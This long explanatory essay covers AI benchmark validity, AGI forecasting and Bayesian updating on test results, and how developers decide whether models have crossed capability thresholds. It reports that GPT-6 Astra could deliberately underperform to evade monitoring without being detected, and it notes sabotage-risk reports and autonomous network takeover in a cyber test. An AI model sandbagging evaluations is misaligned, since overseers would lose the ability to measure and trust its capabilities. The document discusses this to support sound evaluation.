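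Psychologists have long worried about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They want a definition of the ability, tasks that cover it fairly, and scores that rise and fall with other signs of it. The scores should also not depend much on anything else. A maths exam in a language that half the pupils can't read fails this last requirement, even if every question is good.

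AI benchmarks often don't reliably measure the abilities they are meant to test. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure an ability such as reasoning without a clear or agreed definition of it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Some also unintentionally included a second task. For example, a model can solve a logic puzzle but still fail because it didn't give its answer in the exact format required.

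A test can also be valid for one group and not for another. Vocabulary tests are a good guide to general intelligence among people who grew up speaking the same language, because people learn words by understanding what they read and hear. A program that only looked words up in a dictionary could also get full marks, but its score would not be evidence of general intelligence. The same seems to be true of the ARC grid puzzles. Cognizant's small model got 76% on the first version but only about 17% on the second, so its skill hardly carried over even to harder puzzles in the same format. GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both versions and can do many other things. The same score is better evidence of general intelligence if the model was not built for the puzzles and has not had a lot of practice at them.

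In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses people who draw sweeping conclusions from Astra's feats of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He is right that no single feat proves general ability, but a part can still be evidence about the whole if it is representative. Results on a benchmark whose tasks were a fair sample of what people can do would therefore be evidence about general ability. The ARC games all have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they sample only a narrow range of what people can do.

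### Moving the goalposts

Each time a machine has passed one of these tests, somebody has said that it was never a good test of general intelligence. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and their complaint is reasonable in the case of ARC. In 2019 Chollet said that the puzzles could measure human-like general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between machines and people. When a machine did well, he said that the puzzles showed rather little about its intelligence, and ARC Prize brought out a harder version. A defender of chess as a test of intelligence could have said the same after Deep Blue and moved on to Go, then poker. If the test is always replaced with one that machines still fail, no result could ever count as evidence of AGI.

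It can be rational to trust a test less because a machine has passed it. Suppose somebody gives a system a 10% chance of being AGI and thinks the test is equally likely to have a false-pass rate of 3% or 80%. An AGI would pass 95% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that the false-pass rate is 80% rises from 50% to 87%, and the probability that the system is AGI rises from 10% to 20%. The person should make both updates. Trusting the test less without also raising the probability of AGI is moving the goalposts in the bad sense, and refusing to trust the test any less is also a mistake.

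A sceptic who raises their estimate after one test should raise it again after further passes. If the system passed two more tests that the sceptic was equally unsure about, and the tests were independent, the probability of AGI would rise to 37% and then 57%. Successive versions of ARC are far from independent, since the same people design them and the first two share a format, so the true rise would be smaller, but it should not be zero. Someone who was at 10% before o3 and is still at 10% after Astra needs to explain what they learned in between that counted against AGI.

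Raising the bar is easier to defend when the person doing it can point to a specific way to pass without the ability being tested. Anyone could see that Deep Blue won by searching. The case was less clear for o3, because the small specialists came later. But when Chollet announced o3's score, he made a prediction that could have turned out false: the system might get less than 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would get more than 95% without training. The released o3, which was a different version, got about 3%. The average person got 60%, well below his figure for a smart person, so ARC-AGI-2 was harder for people than the prediction might suggest, but people still scored far higher than o3.

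The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar distinction for scientific theories. Scientists often adjust a theory when a result goes against it, and Lakatos thought this was fine if the adjusted theory predicted something new and at least some of the predictions came true. He called a research programme degenerating if each adjustment only explained away the last awkward result. By that standard, ARC-AGI-2 was a justified correction, but someone who says the next feat won't count either, without saying what would count, is protecting a belief.

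ARC Prize quotes Chollet's view, from December 2024, that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By this criterion, the test for AGI is trying to make a new benchmark each time systems pass the last one. Finding tasks that people can do and the best systems can't is evidence against AGI, while searching hard and finding none would be evidence for it.

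The criterion does rule something out, but a system could be AGI and not meet it. People are easily fooled by optical illusions that would not affect a simple camera, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. An AGI might have its own odd weaknesses, so people could go on inventing tasks that defeat it for a very long time. If they fail to find such tasks, the strength of that evidence depends, as with any failed search, on how much effort and imagination they put into looking.

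Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The results will show whether ARC Prize is keeping to its own standard. If ordinary people can do these tasks and the best models can't, Chollet's criterion will have worked as he described it. If most people can't do them either, a model's failure wouldn't be evidence of whether it has the breadth of a human mind, and the critics' complaint about moving goalposts would be fair.

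## How forecasters should update, and how they have

About 1,800 people have used the forecasting site Metaculus to predict when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The site combines their answers into a median, a date that the group thinks the event is as likely to precede as to follow. Writers often quote this date as a forecast of AGI, but the question is about a specific test. A single system has to do four things:

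- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to see what "it" refers to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
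- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four requirements as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to meet all four.

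A system has to pass every part of a test like this. That may not happen until long after systems become able to do it, because somebody has to run all the parts and publish the results. An AI company gains little by showing that its best model can explore a video game from 1984. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some system will be able to meet all four criteria by a certain date, a 50% chance that somebody then runs them all on it, and an 80% chance that Metaculus accepts the results. The chance that the question resolves by that date is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. A breakthrough that raised the 90% to 99% would raise this only to about 40%.

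Mollick's count may also have been generous. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the conversation the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators took that criterion to require reasonably well-informed judges, but GPT-4.5 had faced untrained judges for five minutes at a time. As for the SAT criterion, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten exams, and outsiders can't easily check how many.

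### Why the date moved later

The median date has moved both much earlier and much later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* described a median date about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 median. The table also shows a harder Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system.

| Snapshot | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
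| The Decoder's report | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | May 2027 | |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

An October 2026 copy of the page still shows the July figures. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick pointed out in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release. This is odd because AI systems had improved enormously in between.

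Some of the delay would occur without any news. Each month that passes without the event rules out the earliest dates, so forecasters have to move that probability to later ones. Someone who thinks the event has an 8% chance of happening each month will always give a median between eight and nine months away, so their date slips by a month every month.

Forecasts on a narrower question behaved much like this. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* concerns an AI that can learn the game in under half an hour. In December 2024, the median of about 60 forecasters was July 2025. By May 2025 the median had slipped to January 2026, and in August it was February 2026. Each time, the forecast date was six to nine months away.

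In December 2024, the median forecast for weakly general AI was May 2027, 29 months away. If forecasters had given it the same chance of arriving each month, provided it hadn't already arrived, and had learned nothing else by June 2026, their median would still have been 29 months away, in November 2028. The actual median was June 2028, five months earlier. So the date could move later even though forecasters had become slightly more optimistic. This explanation works less well if they had concentrated their probability around May 2027, because few of their likely dates would have passed by June 2026.

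In April 2026 Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quoted a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, who wrote that if a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". A forecaster who believed this had reason to expect a long wait before AI met the Atari criterion, but that reason became much weaker in September, when GPT-6 Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games.

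Other forecasters probably read the criteria more closely. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market with looser rules, one trader bet against it because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Anyone who realises that nobody plans to run the full test should choose a later date, even though they have learned nothing about how capable AI is.

Comparing the two questions can help separate these explanations. The harder one requires a system to get through two hours of adversarial questioning in text, images and audio, and to have general robotic skills, such as assembling a detailed model car from instructions, but it doesn't involve an Atari game. Between June and July 2026, the median moved earlier by almost ten months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for the harder question. If forecasters had changed their minds only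 about the Atari game, the median for the harder question would have stayed where it was. News about capabilities is therefore a better explanation for the July change.

A simple test that people are eager to run can have the opposite result. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024 and concerned the original ARC puzzles. The median forecast was July 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize published o3's scores. Only four people had made forecasts, and even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see a quarter of events arrive before their lower quartile, so this one early result is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The resolution also depended on how the criteria were read, because the o3 preview exceeded 85% only in the run that went far over the leaderboard's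 computing limit.

### A test and what people mean by it

These questions use operational tests, which are stated procedures whose outcomes decide whether a term applies. Forecasters need something like this so that their predictions can be scored. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses a prediction that lacks one. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual State of AI Report, which makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The last prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". The report counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true, and by that rule two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" comes with no definition and so has no conditions to check, which means Greg Brockman could already call it correct while Gary Marcus could call it wrong whatever happens.

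Even a clear operational test can fail to capture what people mean by AGI. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* points out that judges in an adversarial Turing test might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. It adds that an AI might also pass the test and change very little, perhaps because it cost more than a human worker.

The four criteria for weakly general AI have the same problem. A company could train one language model specifically on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. That single system might meet the criteria, but this would not show that it could learn a fifth task. A system that could learn almost anything might also never meet them, because nobody had tested it on the game.

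A small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the harder Metaculus question will not be what the market's creator would call AGI. On that estimate, a "yes" on Metaculus would leave the probability of AGI, as the creator uses the word, at only 24%.

People still quote forecasts of when AI will pass the test as forecasts of AGI, partly because the questions have "general AI" in their titles and the criteria only in the details below. The Decoder's headline, for example, used "human like AI" for a test made up of an SAT paper, pronoun questions, a chat and a video game. In a discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* in March 2023, one reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that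 the question forecasts its specific criteria, not weak AGI.

Some forecasters may also answer the title instead of the criteria. If half of them are predicting when somebody will complete the four tasks and the other half are predicting AGI, the median may not be a good forecast of either.

Definitions can also explain much of the gap between published dates. Lee compares "AGI 2027" with the median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* adds that the panel was predicting when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects most of the panel to agree only in 2050, should therefore answer 2050.

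### How forecasts of capabilities turned out

Forecasts of particular capabilities are easier to score, and most recent ones underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

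| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

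The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Forecasters had made this mistake before. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the first results on two benchmarks were far better than most of the forecasters had thought likely. The forecasters did better on the economy. Todd notes that most expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and that there hasn't been one.

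Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. The first is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. Averaging the two can be sensible at first, but the forecast needs to change quickly as new scores come in. Suppose the two trends start out equally likely, and then a score comes in that had a 50% chance on the faster trend and a 5% chance on the slower one. The faster trend is now 91% likely, so the next forecast should be close to it.

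His other mistake was to think in percentage points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, though the gain may look very small. If progress continues at that rate, a score of 10% should rise to about 20%, not 12%.

The LEAP panel came to expect AI to be more important. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth surveys, the share whose most likely scenario was that AI would be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first survey and "technology of the century" in the eighth. The eighth survey closed on 11 May 2026, too early to capture the panel's reaction to that autumn's developments in mathematics.

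It is harder to say how much forecasts of AGI have changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* derives median dates of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts from a 2022 tournament. But these dates are for "advanced AI", and the paper calculated them by putting the participants' forecasts into someone else's model of how much computing advanced AI would need. Comparing 2060 with LEAP's 2050 would mean comparing different people, definitions and methods.

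### Before the result

Before a test, a forecaster should write down how probable a given result is if the system is AGI and how probable it is if not, because once people know the result, they can easily feel that any system could have achieved it.

Suppose a forecaster shared Todd's 7% estimate for a great mathematical result by the end of 2027, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then, and thought an AGI would produce such a result half the time. AGI then accounts for 5 of the 7 percentage points. The other 2 points come from the 90% chance that there is no AGI, so the probability of the result without AGI is about 2.2%. If the result arrives, the forecaster's probability of AGI should rise from 10% to 5/7, or about 71%.

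Many people would refuse to go that high, arguing that a specialist in mathematics could have done it. They may be right, but they should then admit that their 2.2% was much too low. If they had used a likelihood of 30%, they would have forecast a 32% chance of the result, not 7%. Writing the numbers down makes it harder for forecasters to be surprised by a result yet learn nothing from it.

AI systems could help produce these numbers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But a likelihood is a conditional forecast, the probability of a result if something else is true. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse.

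Forecasters should also predict what systems will be able to do separately from whether anyone will call them AGI, so that a change in one doesn't hide a change in the other. People who disagree about what AGI is can still agree on whether a prediction about capabilities came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten such predictions, two in each of five areas such as mathematics and video games. In each area, it gave one task about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and a harder task about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with only a generic harness. If the probabilities are right, about five of the ten predictions should come true (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5).

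Alexander takes a similar approach in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Medians don't add up exactly, but on these figures AI would be doing half of knowledge work around the mid-2040s, ten years later than someone who heard only "AGI by 2034" might expect.

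### Results with a common cause

Passing three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, gives a combined ratio of 27 only if the results are independent. That would raise the probability of AGI from 10% to 75%. If the three tests are really the same test under different names, the combined ratio is still 3, and the probability rises only to 25%.

Most real cases are in between. Suppose, as earlier, that a quarter of the systems that are not AGI are skilled test-takers, which pass 90% of the time, and that the rest pass 10% of the time. To get a ratio of exactly 3, suppose that an AGI passes 90% of the time instead of 95%. Each kind of system passes or fails each test independently, but the forecaster doesn't know which kind is taking the tests:

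| Passes in a row | Ratio if results are independent | Probability of AGI | Ratio with skilled test-takers | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 3.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | 3.86 | 30% |
| 3 | 27 | 75% | 3.98 | 31% |

For three passes, the ratio in the fourth column is

0.9³ / (0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³) = 3.98

With more tests the ratio approaches 4 but never exceeds it, because a quarter of the systems that are not AGI do as well as an AGI. A hundred more passes would hardly change the probability. A different kind of test would help much more. If an AGI would pass it 90% of the time and every other system, including the skilled test-takers, only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability from 31% to 80%.

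Before counting a new success as separate evidence, a forecaster should therefore ask how likely it was for a non-AGI system that had already achieved the earlier ones. The same caution applies when judging forecasters. Faster AI progress than expected could explain most of Todd's misses, so they may not be separate mistakes. Similarly, 1,800 people on Metaculus amount to fewer than 1,800 independent sources, since many of them read the same news.

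### Results that nobody announces

Companies and journalists prefer to publicise impressive results. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but not the 62.7% that ARC Prize measured with its standard harness. Both scores were real, but a reader who saw only the higher one would have overestimated how reliably Astra does well.

As in the earlier case of a company that tested ten versions of a system, a forecaster should ask how likely the announcement was, not how likely the pass was. If a company ran four independent tests like the invented one and announced any pass, a system that is not AGI would pass at least one 76% of the time, and the announcement would raise the probability of AGI only from 10% to 13%. If the forecaster doesn't know how many tests the company ran, and thinks one and four equally likely, the probability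 rises from 10% to 17%.

Silence can also be evidence that a system is not AGI. Suppose a company publishes every pass and no fails, and there is a 50% chance that it ran a certain test. If it publishes nothing, either it didn't run the test or the system failed. The chance of silence is 52.5% for an AGI and 85% for a system that isn't one, so the probability of AGI falls from 10% to 6.4%. This is a much smaller drop than the one to 0.8% after a published fail, because the company may not have run the test.

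When people do publish their failures, forecasters should count them. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny, a hobbyist who has never won the game, published all three runs. Suppose an AGI would win 60% of its games and another system 10%. One win has a ratio of 6, which would raise the probability of AGI from 10% to 40%. But the whole record has a ratio of

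(0.4² × 0.6) / (0.9² × 0.1) = 1.19

which raises it only to 12%.

When choosing likelihoods, a forecaster should consider the details of the three real attempts as well as whether each was won or lost. Astra came close to winning the first time, which is more likely for a good player than a bad one. It also wrote its own harness, so that wasn't Kenny's work, but it could consult the game's source code. If few people can win NetHack, an AGI with roughly human abilities might not win 60% of its games either.

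### When somebody finds a shortcut

Researchers sometimes discover, long after a system passed a test, an easier way to pass it. Forecasters should then redo the calculation from the probability they had before the pass, using a higher false-pass rate. Suppose someone moved from 10% to 26% after the pass on the invented test, and researchers then find a shortcut that would let 60% of systems that are not AGI pass, instead of 30%. The probability should fall to 15%.

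The probability that the system is AGI should not fall meaningfully below 10%. Even if every system that is not AGI could pass, the pass would leave the probability at 9.5%. Finding a shortcut can make a success worthless as evidence of AGI, but a failure would have been evidence against AGI, reducing the probability to 0.8%.

The probability can fall further if the researchers also find that this system used the shortcut. Suppose 20% of AGIs that pass would use it, compared with 80% of the other systems that pass. The ratio is (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.8), or 0.40, and the probability of AGI falls to about 4%. To make this update, forecasters need evidence of how the system solved the problems, such as a record of its work, as well as the discovery that a simpler program could have solved them.

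The same shortcut may also explain passes on other tests, so forecasters need to revise those updates too. They can do this only if they kept the likelihoods they used for each result. A forecaster who remembers only a current estimate of 78% can't tell how much of it depended on the test that turned out to be easy.

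## Deciding when a capability threshold may have been crossed

A company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, whereas a forecaster can give a probability and wait for more evidence. Some companies, contracts and laws therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which something has to change. It is often unclear whether a system has crossed one, but people can still make a sensible decision by weighing how likely each possible mistake is and how bad it would be.

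### How probable is probable enough

Let p be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, and suppose that the decision is whether to add safeguards. Adding them needlessly costs C, in delays and lost customers. Failing to add them when the system is over the threshold costs D more than adding them would have. Someone who adds them can expect to lose (1 − p) × C, and someone who doesn't can expect to lose p × D. So it is better to add them if

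p × D > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + D)

If C is 1 and D is 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%.

In the running example, where the threshold is AGI, the probability that the system is AGI is 26% after a pass. The system is probably not AGI, but the person should still add the safeguards, because the expected loss is 13 without them and 0.74 with them. After a fail, the probability is 0.8%, the expected loss without safeguards is 0.39, and they aren't worth adding.

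The person should have been planning safeguards before the test, because their initial 10% probability that the system was AGI was already above the cut-off. A pass doesn't change that. The test is useful because they can stop if the system fails. Adding safeguards without testing has an expected loss of 0.90. Testing first, and adding them only after a pass, reduces this to 0.52. Of that, 0.27 comes from systems that pass without being AGI, and 0.25 comes from the five in every thousand systems that are AGI but fail.

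If a needless safeguard were as harmful as a missing one, the cut-off for acting would be a 50% probability that the system is over the threshold. Someone who won't act until a system is *probably* over the threshold is therefore treating the two mistakes as equally bad. People who disagree about whether a 26% probability amounts to "evidence of AGI" can still agree on the safeguards, because the rule only compares the probability with the cut-off.

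### Ruling in and ruling out

Few tests are good for both ruling a capability in and ruling it out. A success rules the capability in only if the system could hardly have succeeded without it, and a failure rules the capability out only if a system that had it could hardly have failed.

With a cut-off of 2% and a starting probability of 10%, the tester mainly needs to rule the capability out. The odds have to fall from 1 to 9 to below 1 to 50, so a fail must be at least 5.6 times as likely for a system below the threshold as for one above it. On the invented test it is 14 times as likely, but if AGIs passed only 85% of the time instead of 95%, a fail would no longer be enough to rule the capability out.

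A failed test therefore rules out little if the system wasn't tested under conditions that let it do its best. A tester might allow too little time, provide the wrong tools or give the system only one attempt. In the earlier example of a harness that discards a model's reasoning, AGIs passed 50% of the time and other systems 10%. A fail then leaves the probability of AGI at 5.8%, so the person should still add the safeguards. Careless testing produces more fails, which will reassure people without good reason if they ignore how the tests were run.

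Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A newer problem is that a model might fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to underperform, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so of its own accord. It does mean that failing a test is less reliable evidence that a model lacks a capability.

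Easy tests are useful only while models fail them. In the earlier example of a test that nearly every system passes, a fail lowered the probability of AGI from 10% to 1.1%, which is low enough to do without safeguards, but a pass barely raised it. Once all models pass such a test, it can't show whether they are safe or dangerous.

### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. One threshold concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model too close to it needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to block that help and make the model harder to steal.

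When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic later explained that because Opus 4 had done better on tests, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

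A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was slightly confused about how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would see the same safeguards in both cases, but Anthropic would believe different things about the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

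The policy required safeguards unless Anthropic could rule the capability out, as the decision rule recommends when a missing safeguard would be much worse than a needless one. The rule also requires the downsides of acting to be fairly small, and here they probably were. Anthropic expected the new filters to need moderately more computing power and to block some harmless questions. It also gained practice in running the safeguards before it was sure they were needed. The downsides can grow, however. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complains that Fable 5 handed the conversation over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

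Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would also persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that this had mostly not happened, because the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish, which is a strong reason not to wait for conclusive results.

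A company may restrict its product because of a 10% chance that it has crossed a capability threshold, but that chance may not persuade competitors to restrict theirs. They have their own estimates of the risk, and they would bear the burden of any restrictions they adopted. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made for a weak external case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer relies on fixed safety levels. It states that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, and it commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its own models. This is more honest about the tests' limits, but it leaves more to judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that developers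 may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The new policy also changed what Anthropic promised to do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. On that argument, a lone pause prevents less harm than it seems to, so D in the rule is smaller and the cut-off is higher. That may be true, but a company that profits from continuing has a reason to find it convincing.

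In its 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, Anthropic handles two biological and chemical thresholds differently. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with making new ones. In July, Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it doesn't have to decide whether the model really has them. It does decide for CB-2. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards.

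"Some uncertainty" is too vague for the decision rule. Suppose it means a 5% chance that the model is above CB-2. If the cost of applying stricter safeguards needlessly is 1 and the cost of missing a crossing is 50, the cut-off is about 2%, and Anthropic should act as if the model had crossed the threshold. If the safeguards are expensive enough to raise the first cost to 10, the cut-off is 17%, and Anthropic need not. The strength of the verdict also depends on how well Anthropic tested the model. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas and advice in tests. Those failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability if the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it.

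In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's separate claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to the review, Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The staff know the work well, but their views are far from independent because they all work at the same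 company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

A company can also keep a model below a threshold by changing the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2 to better match the danger the company had in mind. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it could help. Anthropic publishes a log of such changes, so readers can at least tell a new threshold from new evidence about a model.

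### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

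On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It had come to this view the night before. It was already tightening security and monitoring, and it paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. The model had a perfect score on one test, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so the company built another test from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with safeguards it considered sufficient. If OpenAI had waited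 for this conclusion before tightening security, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports less dramatic results. Astra solved 39% of one set of hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, and none of the most difficult ones. These failures count against the rating only if a Critical model would probably have solved those challenges. OpenAI's definition requires a model to succeed against "many" systems, not all, and doesn't specify a number.

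In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) added evidence from its hardest test, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one.

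However, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login details. They therefore started from a position that an attacker would normally have to reach first. The results are good evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside such a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. The extra access can't fully explain the successes, because Sol failed, presumably with the same advantage. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

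Suppose someone was already 80% sure that Astra was Critical, and that a Critical model would pass AISI's test 95% of the time. Suppose a model below the threshold would pass 20% of the time without the error and 50% of the time with it. Passing the intended test would have raised the probability that Astra was Critical to 95%, while passing the flawed one raises it to 88%. The error weakens the evidence, but OpenAI should have applied its safeguards either way, since 80% was already far above any plausible cut-off.

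The newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% success rate would have only a 5% chance of doing that, so the newer model's success rate on this network is probably higher. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences between this network and a real one. It was small, it had no staff or AI system responding to the attack, and one important protection was switched off.

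AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. That was the right choice for measuring capability, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. But the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released version. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the results show. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test.

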